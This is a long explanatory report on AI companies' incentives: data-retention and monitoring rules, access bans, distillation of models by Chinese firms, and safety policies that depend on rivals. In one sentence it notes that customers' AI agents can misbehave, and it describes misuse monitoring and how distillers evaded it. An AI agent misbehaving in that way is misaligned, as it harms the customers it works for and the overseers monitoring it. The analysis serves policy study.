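On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Businesses that wanted to use either model had to let Anthropic or their cloud provider store their prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that a single request might not reveal.

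The rule applied even when customers bought access through another company. Amazon's cloud customers had to turn on a setting that shares data with the model's provider before they could use these models (AWS, *Data retention*). When Fable 5 launched, GitHub (2026) noted that it required data retention in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, unlike the other Claude models there.

By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*.

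Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their chats, whether or not they had agreed to training, but business customers reacted strongly. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which cites The Verge. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser who works closely with Anthropic as saying that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. It also describes companies turning to open models that they can run on their own computers.

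Some customers feared that Anthropic or OpenAI would use their trade secrets to improve models or build competing products. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that businesses give up their proprietary knowledge, as well as their money, when they buy AI. Microsoft also sells AI services, so it benefits if customers distrust its competitors. Anthropic denied that it wanted the data for training, and said it had never trained on business data without explicit permission and never would.

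Anthropic had warned in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but it called the storage essential for stopping sophisticated attacks.

### How Anthropic gave way

OpenAI did not follow. It announced on August 19, 2026, that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read the conversations.

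By early September, Anthropic was backing away from its rule for enterprise customers, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. The system works in four steps:

1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's replies in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.
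2. Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud provider's in some deployments, analyze a rolling window of this data.
3. If they find signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or an attempt to develop a cyberattack, they create an alert that contains no prompts or replies.
4. The customer's security team investigates, using its own records.

The system was not ready when Anthropic announced it. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. A public beta of the system began in November, and Anthropic still offered the temporary arrangement for the newer Fable 5.2, according to its *Covered Models*.

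For those customers, the temporary arrangement weakened monitoring that Anthropic had called essential only weeks earlier. Anthropic limited the risk by choosing which customers could use it and usually restricting it to their internal applications. The live classifiers remained on, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement if a customer misused it. Banks and hospitals are unlikely to plan cyberattacks, though their credentials can be stolen and their AI agents can misbehave. Even so, Anthropic reduced its safety margin before the replacement was available.

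Revenue is a much better explanation for this retreat than a wish for training data, because Anthropic did not train on these customers' data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Consumer subscribers, whose chats Anthropic can train on, got no such exemption. If data had been the main concern, Anthropic would have had more reason to accommodate those subscribers.

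### What customer-held storage restores

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should restore much of the monitoring that zero retention removes, because automated systems can again compare requests over time. It also sends alerts to people who know the customer's business. For example, a bank's own security team may recognize an authorized test of its network that an outsider would mistake for an attack.

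But if the system analyzes each customer's records separately, it may miss an attacker who uses accounts at several organizations. It also relies on the customer to investigate, which works well when a thief or a malfunctioning agent is harming the customer, but badly when the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI's design partly addresses this problem by telling OpenAI the category and severity of each alert, so that it can decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI cannot see the conversation unless the customer shares it.

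Pogorelec reports that Anthropic also cannot use the customer-held data to train models or classifiers. The classifiers can still protect these customers, but Anthropic must use other sources, including consumer chats, to train them to recognize new kinds of misuse. If businesses face attacks that consumers rarely do, Anthropic may be slower to recognize those attacks.

The terms now differ greatly between consumers and businesses:

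| Arrangement | Training | Storage | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic consumer plan, training on | Yes | Five years | Anthropic may process it for safety |
| Anthropic consumer plan, training off | No, with exceptions for flagged chats and feedback | 30 days | Anthropic may still process it for safety |
| Anthropic business plan, strongest models, standard terms | Only with permission | At least 30 days | Anthropic may keep it longer |
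| Anthropic business plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | No | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer gets an alert |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | Only if the customer opts in | OpenAI keeps none | OpenAI keeps images that may show child abuse |

OpenAI's consumer users can also opt out of training on their conversations, according to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence*. But zero retention is not available on its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Both companies offer zero retention mainly to large customers. Wheeler notes that by 2025 other major AI providers had also made training on consumer data the default.

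### Whether monitoring costs the developer useful data

A developer has a reason to monitor less if monitoring drives away people whose conversations it wants for training. This incentive doesn't apply to the business customers who objected to Anthropic's rule, because Anthropic did not train on their text.

Their departure might still have deprived Anthropic of some other information. Anthropic and OpenAI both collect metadata about how business customers use their products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that OpenAI uses it to understand how people use its services, and that Anthropic aggregates and anonymizes it. Neither company trains models on it. Some security experts told Forlini that AI companies may still have subtle ways to learn from customers' operations and improve later models. If so, a developer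 that lost a large customer would also lose some knowledge, though this would probably matter much less than the lost revenue.

Consumers are a better test, since Anthropic does train on their chats. After the 2025 change, EMARKETER reported that some Reddit users were reconsidering Claude and called the five-year storage period heavy-handed. These comments do not show how many people left. The complaint was also about long storage for training, whereas the 30-day storage Anthropic used for monitoring predated the change.

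A consumer who objects to training can turn it off and remain a customer. Anthropic then can't train on that person's chats, but it keeps the subscription and can still monitor the chats for 30 days. The opt-out therefore lets Anthropic keep monitoring people who might otherwise leave over training. Without it, Anthropic would have to weigh the value of the training data against the loss of those customers.

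Letting users opt out could still make the training data less representative. Lawyers, doctors and programmers with confidential work may be especially likely to opt out, and their chats may contain the difficult problems that a developer most wants. These users object to Anthropic keeping or learning from their work, so looser monitoring would not change their minds. Shorter storage or better anonymization would be more likely to persuade them.

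Monitoring also drives away people who intend to misuse the model. Their conversations do little to make Claude a better assistant, but a team building classifiers needs examples of misuse. Banning such users immediately yields fewer examples than watching them first, so a developer has to weigh the extra examples against the harm these users might do before it bans them.

### Laws that require storage or deletion

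Developers don't fully control how long they keep chats. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse for human review, even for customers with zero-retention contracts.

A court can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. The requirement to keep new conversations ended in September 2025. The order did not cover business customers with zero-retention API contracts, so a customer worried about lawsuits has a reason to want zero retention even if it trusts the developer.

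By contrast, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it for their stated purposes, and gives people a right to have it deleted in many circumstances. It also restricts the use of data collected for one purpose for another, so a company that stores chats to detect attacks cannot automatically start training on them. Wheeler points out that Anthropic's privacy policy refers to a "legitimate interest" in making sure AI has a positive impact on society. The GDPR accepts legitimate interests as a basis for using data without consent, but the company must weigh them against the interests of the people concerned, who can object.

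Anthropic promises to leave deleted chats out of future training, but deleting a chat does not remove its influence from models already trained on it. The chat disappears from the user's history at once, though Anthropic can take up to 30 days to delete it from its back-end systems and may keep flagged chats longer. Once it is deleted from those systems, investigators can no longer search it. A user who deletes a chat after several months may therefore do more to limit later investigations than to undo the training.

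Industry rules can restrict who reads the records as well as how long a company keeps them. Banks, law firms and drug companies told Anthropic that only their own cleared staff could see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Those customers could not accept human review by Anthropic even if they agreed with its reasons, so the new system sends alerts to the customer's staff.

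## Access by country: free plans in India and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned firms

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI gave people in India a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan to gain users in a large foreign market. That same season, Anthropic gave up customers by ending sales of Claude to companies under Chinese ownership. If data from users around the world is very valuable, Anthropic's decision looks like a serious mistake.

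### The free plans in India

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month. It allows more messages, images and file uploads than the free version. From November 4, people who signed up during a promotional period got it free for a year. OpenAI said it made the offer to celebrate its first developer event in India, according to The Hitavada's *OpenAI's big bet on India* (2025). The article described India as ChatGPT's second-largest market and one of its fastest growing.

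Google and Perplexity reached Indian users through phone companies. Jio's customers could get Google's AI Pro plan free for 18 months, and Airtel offered all of its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason for its offer. It had struggled to sell subscriptions in India, and its competitors had free plans of their own (Outlook Respawn, *OpenAI To Offer Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Plan in India*, 2025). To claim the free year, users had to add a credit card or an account with UPI, India's instant payment system (Sharma, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Go Free for 12 Months in India Starts Today*, 2025). That requirement probably turned some people away, and a company that wanted only their conversations would have had no reason to impose it.

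The offer did bring OpenAI data, since the company can train on chats from its consumer plans unless users opt out. Data from Indian users may also be worth more than data from the same number of additional Americans, because many Indian languages have relatively little text online. Meta's characters improved greatly in Hindi after the company trained on examples of their failures. But Indians could already use ChatGPT for free, so the offer added only the data from new sign-ups and from the extra use that higher limits allowed.

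The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on November 4, 2026. Subscriptions renew at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Some people who tried to cancel were reportedly offered three months at 99 rupees each. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that the offer could appear after users gave price as their reason for cancelling and Gemini as their alternative.

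If someone cancels and goes back to the free version, OpenAI loses the subscription but keeps receiving their chats. If they move to Gemini, OpenAI loses both, so the discount could be meant to keep either the subscription or the chats. In August 2026, ahead of a planned public share sale, OpenAI also announced ads for Free and Go users in India, which gives it another way to earn money from them (IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026)). It is too early to tell how many people will pay, and Google's 18-month plans will not start to expire until spring 2027.

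These reports contain no evidence that OpenAI loosened its refusals or monitoring to win Indian users. It lowered the price instead. A developer that wants more data can get it by offering discounts, so even a strong data flywheel need not lead it to relax a safety restriction. It would do so only if that seemed cheaper than attracting users through discounts or other spending.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

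Anthropic's terms already banned the use of Claude in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies could buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent company, for example, could no longer be a customer.

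Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that Chinese law can force Chinese-owned firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. These firms might use Claude to build products for the military, or to improve their own models and compete with American companies. The ban therefore protected Anthropic's business as well as national security.

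An executive told the Financial Times that Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned firms could reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and that rivals might win some of the business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) noted that no US AI company had limited its sales this way before.

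Anthropic has since put more effort into enforcement. It began checking some users' identities in April 2026 and may ask them for a government ID and a selfie. In July it stepped up detection of unauthorized use after reports that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had got around the ban through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

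In November, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to ban employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explained that the rule already existed. Anthropic had published a new usage policy, but its list of supported countries had not changed since May.

The checks may also shut out people the rule permits. Anthropic's ban depends on where people are and who owns their employer, not on their nationality. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others who showed one kept theirs. Anthropic has not released totals, so it is unclear how common such closures are or whether they were mistakes.

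The US government imposed a much broader restriction in June 2026, when it barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models (CNA, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. We can learn little about Anthropic's incentives from this episode because the company had no choice.

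### How much data Anthropic gave up

Anthropic announced the ownership rule one week after it told consumers that it would train on their chats by default. It clearly wanted more data, but the rule lost it very little, because the customers it turned away were companies and Anthropic does not train on business customers' data without permission. It may have lost some metadata and some chats from those companies' employees who used personal accounts.

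The ban on Chinese-owned firms mainly cost Anthropic revenue rather than training data, and Anthropic accepted that loss. This shows that a developer will sometimes keep an expensive access restriction, but it is a poor test of whether training on user data makes restrictions harder to keep. The older ban on consumers in China is a better test because Anthropic could have trained on their conversations, although China's own rules might have kept Claude out anyway.

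### How distillation works

Anthropic was also worried about distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In a simple version, the developer collects difficult questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and trains the student to produce the remaining ones.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many examples of US AI models being used to train Chinese ones (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

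The original technique, from 2015, uses more information than the text of an answer. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. If the teacher gives word *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training reduces

−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A company that buys answers from Claude sees only the word *w* that Claude chose, so it trains the student to reduce −log *q*(*w*) instead. Suppose the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 30%. The original method conveys both numbers at once, while a single answer contains only one of the words. Over many answers the average comes to the same thing, so distillation from text works but needs more examples.

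A company that distills a rival's model doesn't need its own users. It writes the questions, pays for the answers, and can reuse those answers in later training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appealed to Chinese developers with limited computing power because they could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of running another very large campaign, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

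The US government made its own accusations on September 8 in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named those four companies as well as StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

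China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that the agencies provided no evidence.

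Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic says the companies used fake accounts to get those outputs. The Chinese charge of a double standard has some merit, because American companies also benefit from Chinese models. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on an open model from Moonshot, one of the six, although Moonshot had published that model for others to use.

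The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has inconsistent dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the agencies say R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but it can't have used GPT-5 for the original R1.

### How much distillation explains

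A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The scale of the campaigns shows that the companies found distillation worth the money, but not how much their models depend on it. The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is central. Measuring that dependence would require comparing models trained with and without the American outputs.

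*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, estimates the effect from Anthropic's figures. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert compares this with the 20 billion tokens of example replies used to train Olmo 3, an open American model. He concludes that the data could have meaningfully improved the two companies' models, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. However, Anthropic's figures cover only its own models and only the use it detected.

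Even so, Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. The best models now depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than from another model's outputs. Training on a stronger model's outputs can even make a model worse.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning and that the large gains come afterwards. The author says Zyphra distills too, because it is far cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and that Chinese companies could hire experts at home if they had to. On this view, a complete ban would raise their costs more than it would hold back their models.

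Despite these objections, distillation could still matter in a race. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, but that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later. Good training beforehand also makes reinforcement learning easier, since a model that never succeeds at a task has no successes to learn from.

### A commercial reason to restrict access

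Distillation gives developers a reason to watch their users closely and turn some away. Every answer a developer sells could help train a competing model, so more use can reduce the developer's lead.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose an ordinary account earns a developer $200 a year, and an account used for distillation costs it $20,000 in lost future sales. The developer is considering whether to close a group of suspicious accounts, of which a fraction *q* belong to distillers. Closing them pays if

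20,000*q* > 200(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above about 1%. The developer would gain by closing 90 honest accounts to stop one distiller. If data from each honest account were worth another $10 a year, the threshold would rise only from 0.99% to 1.04%. With these numbers, the value of usage data hardly weakens the case for the restriction.

Distillation is hard to spot in a single account. Anthropic's figures average about 690 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Investigators therefore have to compare many accounts, as they do when looking for cyberattacks. The agencies recommend that AI companies share information with each other and with cloud platforms to help detect distillation. OpenAI was due on November 20 to begin screening outside services that offer direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different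 Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

Such monitoring can help catch people who misuse a model, but a developer that pays for it to protect sales will focus on whoever threatens sales. For example, a competitor using the model to collect math solutions may get more attention than someone using it to harass a former partner.

Some defenses against distillation make AI services worse for honest users. The agencies advise companies to subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it, whereas a refusal would be visible. Lambert thinks Google also stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation. That change gave outsiders less to examine.

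AI developers will not restrict access indefinitely, because they need customers. Lambert expects that no leading laboratory will soon stop selling its models to software developers, although doing so would be the surest way to protect the models. He also doubts that anyone can fully stop distillation while laboratories sell access, and he considers limits on advanced chips far more effective.

### Market share and national leadership

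Both American and Chinese commentators connect leadership in AI with worldwide use. Chen and Li argue that American accusations will not weaken Chinese companies, citing data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In the first week of September 2026, developers there used Chinese models more than American ones for the 19th week in a row. Anthropic justified its ownership rule partly by the danger that Chinese companies would use Claude to compete with American ones worldwide. A center at Fudan University in Shanghai reads a US memo on distillation as an attempt to keep global access to AI aligned with American interests.

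The OpenRouter figures are weak evidence of a lasting lead. They leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and they count tokens rather than users, so a few heavy customers can change the ranking. The most popular model, from the Chinese company Tencent, processed 14.7 trillion tokens that week, up 379% from about 3 trillion the week before.

A widely used model may also give its developer little data. Many leading Chinese models are open, and a company that runs one on its own computers sends the developer no records. Chinese developers could therefore learn little even if China had a large share of the world's AI use. American companies that sell mainly to businesses face a similar limit, since they can rarely train on those customers' data.

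A developer that already has plenty of user records may gain little from collecting more around the world, as the study of Bing found for web search. The strongest argument for worldwide data is that it can cover languages and tasks that the developer's existing users rarely bring up. That argument supports having some users in many countries, which is much easier than having most of the world's users.

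Worldwide market share can matter for other reasons. It brings in revenue for computing power and research, and customers may depend on one country's products. Governments may also care about who can cut off access, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June. Under its ownership rule, Anthropic gives up some of that revenue and influence, but almost none of the data.

If the US government is right that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, American companies have also helped their Chinese rivals by selling worldwide. Those rivals could gain from the American models by using them, without winning over the American companies' users.

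## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and both policies now depend partly on what competitors do. These harms are much rarer and larger than those involved in the competition for ChatGPT's users, but fear of falling behind can weaken these commitments too.

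### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires strong safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research. One clause covers the possibility that a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. In that case "we may adjust our requirements", as the company put it in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It set four conditions:

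1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
2. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to demonstrate this.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model answers every question about pathogens, a refusal by ChatGPT may only send the attacker to the rival. OpenAI would still lose any legitimate users the refusal annoyed. This reasoning holds only if the rival's model is about as capable and attackers can easily access it.

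The fourth condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but how far it may relax its safeguards still depends on what that company does. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions even without this clause. When the company's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The four conditions do not apply to that judgment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases.

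The clause does not allow OpenAI to lower safeguards because it is losing users or their data. But a rival that releases a powerful model with few restrictions may also attract OpenAI's customers, so in practice it would be hard to tell whether OpenAI lowered safeguards for a reason the clause allows or to keep customers.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures could not keep up.

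On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and removed that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave the further reason that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly on safety, and that some future safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build. Citing competition, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

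Anthropic's earlier promise was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organization GovAI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version allowed it whenever another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

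But the rewrite did change what Anthropic does when it is unsure about its rivals. Before, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them in certain cases. The version in force since July 2026 lists three:

- If Anthropic has a model that could automate most AI research, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
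- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their safeguards, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Companies keep much of their work secret, so Anthropic will often lack clear evidence about all its competitors. In those cases none of the three promises applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

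Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk but defends a release would attract less attention. But they came to view the new policy more favorably as they studied it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on overall risk, and they had doubted that it would ever pause. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

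None of the reasons Anthropic gave involves user data. During a pause in training, people would keep using its released models and generating data unless they moved to better products elsewhere. Data could therefore matter to this decision only as part of what Anthropic would lose by falling behind.

### Why a prize for being first reduces caution

Economists have studied races for patents since the 1970s. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), which showed how the value of being first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

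A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Two equally matched labs can each test a model for another month or skip the test. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. A lab that skips the test while its rival does not raises its chance to 60%. Each skipped test adds 4 percentage points to the risk of a disaster that would leave both labs with nothing. First place is worth 100. The table shows a lab's expected payoff for two values of second place:

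| Choices | Second place worth 80 | Second place worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs test | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| This lab skips, rival tests | 88.3 | 65.3 |
| This lab tests, rival skips | 84.5 | 49.9 |
| Both labs skip | 82.8 | 55.2 |

A lab does better by testing when second place is worth 80, whatever its rival does, but by skipping the tests when second place is worth 20. In the second case both labs skip, neither gains an advantage, and each ends up with 55.2 instead of 60. The two columns differ only in the gap between first and second place, since the tests cost the same and prevent the same harm in both.

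A data flywheel could widen that gap by making the first lab's lead last longer. Being first would then be worth more, so a lab would lose more by delaying a release for extra testing. The effect may be small, since in web search the flywheel increased shifts in market share by only about 1%.

A lasting lead could also make the leading lab more careful, because it could slow down without being overtaken. Anthropic's first promise depends on such a lead. Training on user data could therefore weaken safety while labs compete for first place and strengthen it once one of them has a lasting lead.

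### What newer models add

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. In the paper's model, three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster research brings a lab closer to the commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A disaster at any lab ruins all three, so each lab takes into account only part of the danger it creates.

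In the main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. The time *T* depends on the share of computing power, *x*, that labs spend on making models more capable:

e^(*γT*) = 1 + (*x*₀/*x*)^*ε* (e^(*γT*₀) − 1).

Here *x*₀ is the racing share of 50%, *T*₀ is 18 months, *ε* is 0.5 and *γ* is about 0.058 per month. Halving the research share delays the finish only to about 22 months, because the labs' total computing power keeps growing. By the same formula, the share must fall to about 0.06% to stretch the race to 69 months. Gan's common rule would therefore nearly halt capability research for the first few years.

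Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than predicting them with the model. Gan then set the strength of competition in the model so that labs would choose that speed. The calculation shows how strong competition would have to be for labs to race this fast, but it doesn't show that they do.

When only one lab in the model adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partly, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. This gives some support to Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, but it also means that one lab's restraint still reduces the risk somewhat. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

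Gan also summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold and share the risk of disaster. They can race indefinitely only if the risk is low. Slowing down together is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities.

Gan's model leaves out what labs gain from serving customers, so computing power used to serve them does nothing for research. If labs trained on user data, that computing power would also produce data that improves the next model. A limit on research spending would then slow development less than Gan estimates, because labs could move computing power to serving customers and learn from their data.

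### A race between human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in an AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

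Unsafe also paid more in every round:

| Player's choice | Opponent chose Safe | Opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tied. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

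The experiment did not confirm the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% maximum, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The finding about players who were behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis.

In that analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 34% higher for each step they trailed by. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, one step would raise that to about 57%. The result barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048). In a version that left out players' first-round choices, the increase in odds was 27% and not statistically significant.

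The pattern also seems to reverse in some situations. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same estimates imply that trailing by a step lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 16%. The paper's title therefore overstates its results. The effect of opponents' choices was clearer. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had 84% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

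The prize made a tiny lead very valuable. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, has only a 10% chance of a setback even with the 90% maximum, and has an expected payoff of about 99. AI companies seldom face such a sharp divide, because several chatbots with different market shares can all make money.

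Firms may also behave differently for other reasons. Each player decided alone, but a company's decision passes through executives, lawyers and safety staff. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a reckless release can bring lawsuits and a dangerous AI model can hurt outsiders. Because every player had a rival, the experiment also cannot show how much more safely people would act without one.

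### Models kept inside the company

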